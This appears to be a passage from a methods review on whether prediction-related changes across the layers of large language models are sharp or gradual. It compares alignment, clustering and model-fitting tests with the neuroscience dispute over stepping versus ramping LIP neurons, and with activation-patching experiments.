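In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) report a sharp transition between layers that process the context and layers that form the prediction. They located it in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts about which month comes a given number of months after another. The 144 prompts cover every combination of the twelve starting months and intervals of one to twelve months.

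The method averages vectors before measuring and effects afterwards. To change "March" into "June" at a given layer, it averages the vectors for "March" over all the prompts that contain it, does the same for "June", and adds the difference to the vector for "March" in a single prompt. It then measures how far the final logits move towards the new answer. A second intervention changes the vector at the last position, using averages over prompts with the same predicted answer. The curves show the mean effect over many prompts and target months.

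Changing the starting month had its main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the last position had its main effect in roughly the last third. One would expect this if attention carries the needed information from the month to the last position about two-thirds of the way through the layers, so that later edits to the month have little effect.

The sharp changeover suggests that the switch happens at similar depths for most of the prompts. But the 144 prompts are almost identical. They share one template and one final word, and every answer is a month. The switch might happen at different depths for prompts with other wording or other tasks.

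For a wider test, Haim and McNamee used 1,000 short and 1,000 long sequences from Wikipedia, all ending with a full stop. They measured how many independent directions the vectors vary in, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how much the vectors vary along direction $j$. If they vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. This measure has no per-token curve, because a single vector has no variation. Any result therefore depends on which tokens a researcher puts in the set.

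Haim and McNamee compared the full stops with the tokens three positions earlier, which vary from one sequence to the next. For the full stops, the ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then stayed fairly stable. For the other tokens, the curves were broader and often had several peaks.

They also tested whether tokens whose vectors point in similar directions lead to similar predictions. For the full stops, this correlation grew gradually with depth. For the tokens three positions earlier, it was absent in the early layers and became clearly positive only in the later phase. Both sets of tokens came from the same models and sequences, but only the result for the tokens three positions earlier suggests a separate late stage. Haim and McNamee list their emphasis on representations averaged across contexts as a limitation of the study.

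## Tests that separate sharp steps from gradual change

To find out whether predictions change abruptly or gradually, researchers have to examine the curves of individual tokens, not just their average. They can look at the spread of values at one layer, align the curves at their transition layers before averaging, or fit competing models to each token's curve. Each test can produce the wrong result when the curves are noisy, as psychologists and neuroscientists learned from similar data.

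The two 32-layer populations from the earlier example share one mean curve. Each step token gains 1 at a single layer between 9 and 24, while each shared-slope token, here called a ramp token, gains 1/16 at every layer in that range. Now each of these 16 layers also adds a random amount to each token, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. These amounts accumulate in the residual stream but cancel out in the average, so the two mean curves still match, and one can calculate how each test would turn out.

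### Clusters at one layer

At layer 16, the step tokens form two clusters, one around 0 and one around 1, while the ramp tokens form a single cluster around 0.5. By then the noise has built up to a standard deviation of 0.28, which blurs the edges of the clusters, but 62 per cent of the ramp tokens still lie between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 18 per cent of the step tokens. At later layers, the ramp cluster moves upwards, while the two step clusters stay where they are and tokens pass from one to the other.

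This test needs a continuous metric, because top-1 correctness produces two clusters in any population. It also needs steps that are large compared with the noise, because two equal clusters merge into one when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. In the step population, the noise has grown to 0.35 by layer 20, so the quarter of tokens that have not yet jumped form little more than a bulge on the side of the larger cluster.

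Judging clusters by eye is unreliable, so Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test on the losses of their retrained Qwen models. The test measures the largest gap between the distribution of the data and the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. For the training mixture with 10 per cent MMLU questions, the gap would have been very unlikely if the losses had come from a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

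Two clusters rule out a slope that all tokens share, but they are weak evidence of steps. Suppose that each token follows a smooth logistic curve with scale $s$, and that the centres of these curves are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_T$. Without any noise, the values at the middle layer form two clusters whenever

$$\sigma_T > \sqrt{2}\,s.$$

A logistic curve takes $4.4s$ layers to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its rise, so two clusters appear once $\sigma_T$, the standard deviation of the tokens' centres, exceeds about a third of that width. If every token took ten layers to change, a standard deviation of just over three layers would be enough. A single moving cluster is more informative because large steps at scattered layers can't produce one unless noise hides the steps, although many small steps per token could.

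### Lining up the transitions

Smith and Ell call an ordinary average over learners a forward learning curve because it runs forward from the first block of trials. Estes's warning about such averages had limited effect on animal research. According to *Slow or sudden*, most researchers moved on to studying groups of small animals, and averaging over those groups was one reason they came to see learning as slow and gradual.

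A mean curve can still count against a theory of individual learning, if one works out which mean the theory predicts. But to see the shape of individual changes, psychologists also use backward curves, which line learners up at the point where each one met some standard, such as ten correct answers in a row. For tokens, the aligned average is

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i(T_i + k),$$

where $T_i$ is the transition layer of token $i$ and $k$ counts layers from there. If the researcher knows the transition layers of the step population, $A(k)$ jumps from 0 to 1 in one layer. The ramp tokens all reach their halfway point at layer 16, so aligning them there changes nothing and the slope remains.

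In practice, researchers have to estimate $T_i$ from the curve. The obvious choice, the layer with the largest increase, can create a jump in the aligned average even when no token has a step. Each of a ramp token's 16 gains is 0.0625 plus normally distributed noise, and the largest of 16 normally distributed amounts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a noise level of 0.1, the largest gain is therefore about 0.0625 + 0.177 = 0.24. The other 15 gains total about 0.76, or about 0.05 each. The aligned average of ramp tokens climbs slowly, jumps by nearly five times as much as in the neighbouring layers, and climbs slowly again. With a noise level of 0.25, the jump would be 0.50, about 15 times the neighbouring gains.

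Backward learning curves have the same flaw. Learners who get 80 per cent of trials right from the start and never improve will each eventually give five correct answers in a row. If a researcher aligns the learners at the start of their first such run, their average score is 0 per cent on the trial before it, because a correct answer there would have started the run earlier. The average is then 100 per cent for five trials and 80 per cent after that. Aligning top-1 predictions on the settling layer creates a jump in the same way, which is why the step that Lioubashevski and colleagues found was weak evidence.

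The remedy is to choose the transition layer using one half of the data and average the other half. Researchers studying animals or neurons can split repeated trials this way. Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences, so paraphrases have to replace repeated trials. One could locate the transition for "eight" with the prompt about the animal that spins webs, then measure the curve on a prompt that asks for the same number in other words. If the random gains differ between the two wordings, the layer where a ramp token happened to gain most in one is an ordinary layer in the other.

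| Source of the transition layer | Largest rise in the aligned average, steps | Largest rise in the aligned average, ramps |
|---|---|---|
| The same curve | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Another wording, with steps at the same layer | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Another wording, with steps moved by up to one layer | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The last row shows a drawback of aligning on a paraphrase. The paraphrase may move the transition to a different layer, since it changes the number of tokens and the order of the information. If the step comes one layer earlier, at the same layer and one layer later equally often, the aligned average rises by a third of the step's height at each of three layers, and real steps look like a short slope. Both alignments are worth reporting, because aligning on the same curve makes changes look too sharp, while aligning on another wording can make them look too gradual.

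A researcher can limit the movement by changing the prompt as little as possible. The family puzzles of Curth and colleagues would suit this, because swapping "Michael" for another name with the same number of tokens doesn't change the reasoning. But two nearly identical prompts may share most of their random gains, and the artefact would then remain after the split.

The researcher should also compare the measured jump with jumps from simulated ramps that have the same number of layers and the same noise. One can estimate the noise from the difference between the gains of two wordings at the same layer. If the wordings vary independently, the variance of this difference is twice that of a single gain. The researcher then puts the simulated ramps through the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If real and simulated tokens both show a jump of 0.24, the alignment provides no evidence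 of steps.

The random gains in a language model are real changes on the prompt being measured, such as layer 17 adding 0.24 to a token's margin, rather than measurement errors in the usual sense. The aligned average is misleading only as evidence that the token's main change would occur at the same layer however the prompt was worded. A claim about stages usually needs that stronger regularity, because a stage is supposed to do the same work on many inputs.

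The same precaution applies to learning events during training. Wang and colleagues aligned tokens' loss curves by learning times fitted to those same curves. But they also followed some tokens through three independent runs, so the learning times could come from one run and the average from another.

### Fitting competing models

An aligned curve is still an average, and it may combine tokens whose values jump at one layer with tokens whose values rise gradually. Fitting models to each token separately avoids this. A step model assigns the whole gain to one layer, a ramp model spreads it evenly over the layers, and a model with several steps divides it among a few layers. If noise accumulates across layers, fitting the gains from layer to layer is better than fitting the values. A chance rise at layer 12 keeps a token's value high afterwards, so a fit to the values would count that rise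 again at every later layer.

The table gives the average squared error per token, summed over layers 9 through 24. The step model places its step at the layer with the largest gain in the first wording. The researcher then tests the fitted model on a second wording, with transitions at the same layers.

| Population | Step model, first wording | Ramp model, first wording | Step model, second wording | Ramp model, second wording |
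|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| Ramps | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The step tokens are easy to recognise. For the ramp tokens, the step model fits almost as well as the ramp model on the first wording, because its step can fall wherever the largest random gain occurred. Picking the model with the smaller error would count about 45 per cent of the ramp tokens as steps on the first wording, and about 10 per cent on the second. Testing on several new wordings would reduce that share further.

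A choice between only two models also forces an answer on tokens that fit neither. Suppose a token makes $k$ equal steps at different layers and there is no noise. The remaining squared error is

$$\frac{k-1}{k^2}\ \text{ for the step model,} \qquad \frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{16}\ \text{ for the ramp model.}$$

When a token has two or three jumps, the single-step model has a smaller error than the ramp model. The two models tie at four jumps, and the ramp model has the smaller error at five or more. A researcher who compared only these two models would count a token with three separate jumps as having one, and a token with five as having none. Adding a model with several steps fixes this, but a model with 16 steps can fit any curve over these layers, so the researcher then has to use the test on new wordings to check how many of the steps recur.

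It is also important to fit the models before averaging. Psychologists disputed for years whether learning follows a power law or an exponential curve, in which the error shrinks by the same proportion on every trial. As *Power laws of learning and forgetting* explains, the two views can be reconciled, because a 2001 simulation study by R. B. Anderson found that averaging individual curves of various shapes tends to produce something like a power law. In a simple case, each learner's error is $e^{-\lambda t}$ after $t$ trials, and the learning rates $\lambda$ themselves follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The average error is then

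$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

A model comparison on this average would favour a power law even though no learner follows one, and more data would only make the result look more certain.

### The dispute over single neurons

Neuroscientists have tried this kind of model comparison on real data, and their results depended heavily on how they built the ramp model. They disagreed about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain whose average activity ramps during decisions about moving dots. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) argued in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* that this ramp could come from neurons that jump at different times on different trials.

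They studied 40 neurons whose average responses ramped. In their ramp model, a neuron's firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift until it reaches an upper limit. In their step model, the rate jumps once, from an undecided level to a high or a low one. Only the spikes can be observed directly, so fitting either model means considering all the paths the rate could have taken to produce them.

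When the researchers aligned the spikes to the inferred step times, average activity was flat before and after the step. They acknowledged that this didn't rule out ramps. For a formal comparison, they used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises flexibility, and it favoured steps in 31 of the 40 neurons. Among neurons with a clear difference, 25 supported steps and 6 supported ramps. The main score was calculated from the same spikes used to fit the models, and it relied on the penalty instead of a test on new trials.

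Both models fit the average responses reasonably well, with the step model explaining 94 per cent of the variation and the ramp model 78 per cent. They differed more in predicting the variance across trials. The step model explained 40 per cent of the variation in that variance, while the ramp model did worse than a constant would have.

In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison between the step and ramp models was unfair. The step model could jump at any time, but the ramp model had to start at a fixed time. Shadlen and colleagues estimated that the monkey used evidence for about 70 to 300 milliseconds in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000, so it could have started using the evidence at different times on different trials.

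They also cited experiments that presented evidence as a sequence of shapes. Neurons changed their activity a little after each shape, according to how strongly it favoured one choice. If each neuron made only one jump, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more neurons would already have jumped. The effect did not diminish. This is stronger evidence for gradual change than a better fit to a ramp, because the two accounts predict different responses to something the experimenter controls.

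In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) defended the narrower claim that steps described the spikes of most of these neurons better than this kind of ramp did, and they considered data from other tasks irrelevant. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, tried to show that the ramp model itself was poor, an objection that this reply doesn't answer.

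Real neurons often settle at a low but steady rate after the animal has decided against their preferred direction. The step model could reproduce that plateau. The ramp model had an upper limit but no lower one, so a falling rate kept falling towards zero, and any late spikes counted heavily against the ramp model. Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated neurons with the ramp model and ran the original code on them, and it correctly identified ramps, with one exception. When they added 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the code strongly favoured steps, even though every neuron was still ramping.

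The original results fit this explanation. The ramp model fit better in five of the nine neurons with a plateau under 2 spikes per second, but in only four of the other 31, where late spikes were more common. Zylberberg and Shadlen's example also shows that testing a method on simulated data can miss an error if the simulation lacks the feature that causes it.

A comparison across layers could fail in the same way. Suppose a token's margin rises evenly over four layers of a 32-layer model and is flat everywhere else. A ramp model that has to rise through all 32 layers leaves a squared error of 0.22, while a single step leaves 0.19, so the step fits better although the rise was gradual. The ramp model needs flat stretches before and after the rise, with the start and end layers fitted to the data. A ramp one layer wide is a step, so estimating the width is more useful than choosing between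 the labels "sharp" and "gradual".

A better ramp model did change the result for neurons. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski et al. (2019) first gave both models a more realistic account of how spikes vary, and the step model still described more neurons than the ramp model. When they also gave the ramp model a baseline above zero and made its output level off at high rates, it described about as many neurons as the step model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps contained so much random movement that they were hard to tell from steps.

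*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found similarly mixed results in its recordings, classifying about half of the single trials as ramps and half as steps, although the researchers thought other evidence favoured ramps. They also mention a suggestion that how the data are sampled can reverse the classification, even for synthetic data whose true form is known. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* describes a more flexible approach, which estimates the forces acting on the hidden activity instead of choosing between two ready-made models. It treats a ramp as movement down an even slope and a step as an escape over a barrier, and can also find shapes in between.

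Recording many neurons at once avoids some of the guesswork, and Steinemann and colleagues followed single decisions in LIP by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* used such recordings to compare LIP with the superior colliculus, which receives signals from it. The averages in the two areas were similar, but single trials revealed different processes. A ramp in the combined activity doesn't show that each neuron ramps, because neurons could step at different times within the same trial and their sum could still ramp, as Latimer and colleagues pointed out in 2015.

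In a language model, each attention head and each MLP belongs to one layer and writes to the residual stream once, so every contribution to a token's logit margin arrives at a single layer. The margin changes gradually if many layers contribute similar amounts, and jumps if one layer accounts for most of the change. Researchers can also read the whole residual vector at every layer, so they avoid the hardest part of the neuroscientists' problem, which is inferring a hidden firing rate from scattered spikes. The lens can still distort the reading.

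### Patching one task into another

Researchers can also intervene in the model, so they depend less on a lens. Gupta and colleagues did this to test their claim that models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases, first gathering the permitted options and then choosing among them. They ran a model on a sentiment task, where the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative". They copied the vector at the answer position in one layer into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question, where the answers are A, B, C and D, and let the remaining layers finish. They repeated this at different layers and plotted the share of answers that belonged to each task.

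When Gupta and colleagues copied the vector in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered the MMLU question with a letter, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied the vector beyond a transition in the middle of the model. The other models behaved similarly, and the researchers consider this clear evidence of two phases.

Part of the result follows from the method. Copying the vector after the last layer must produce the sentiment answer, because the output step reads nothing else. Copying it before the first layer should change little if both prompts end with the same token. In any model, the share of sentiment answers must therefore rise from near 0 to 100 per cent somewhere between these two points. Only the location and width of the rise are informative, and the width again describes an average over prompts.

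Suppose the share rises by 25 percentage points at each layer from 13 to 16. A quarter of the prompt pairs might switch at each of those layers and not switch back. The same rise could also occur if all the pairs were near a tie at layers 13 to 15, so that small differences switched their answers back and forth. One pair might then give "positive" at layer 13, "B" at layer 14 and "positive" again from layer 15.

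To separate sharp steps from gradual change, one can record a switching layer for each pair of prompts, the earliest layer from which the patched answer remains a sentiment word. If this is also the first layer that produces a sentiment word, the pair switched cleanly. The distribution of switching layers then shows how much of the width of the averaged transition comes from differences between prompts. Combining each of 20 sentiment prompts with each of 20 MMLU questions could also show which of the two prompts the switching layer depends on. If it varied mainly with the sentiment prompt, it would probably reflect when information about the sentiment task reaches the answer position.

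A clean switch in the type of answer doesn't show that the underlying change is abrupt, because answer type is a pass/fail measure. Checking for an abrupt change requires the logit of the best sentiment word minus the logit of the best letter after patching, for each pair and layer. Chen and colleagues did this kind of check when they swapped option letters in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gupta and colleagues did find a transition layer for each prompt with a different method, the tuned lens. They took the earliest layer at which the permitted answers fill the top ranks (the top four for MMLU and the top two for the sentiment task). The average of these layers matched the patching transition in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but was later than the patching transition in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the word "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed among the top predictions on the sentiment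 task, and a lower-case letter sometimes took the place of an MMLU option.

The match in three models is useful, since patching doesn't depend on the lens. But the two averages can agree even if the methods give different layers for every prompt. If both methods detect the same event, the layer where a prompt transitions under the lens should correlate, across prompts, with the layer where it switches under patching.

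The experiment also provides little evidence about the second phase, in which the model is supposed to choose among the options. A sentiment answer to an MMLU question shows which task's options the vector carries, but not whether the model has already picked one. Patching between two questions of the same type tests that choice directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with prompts whose correct letters differed.
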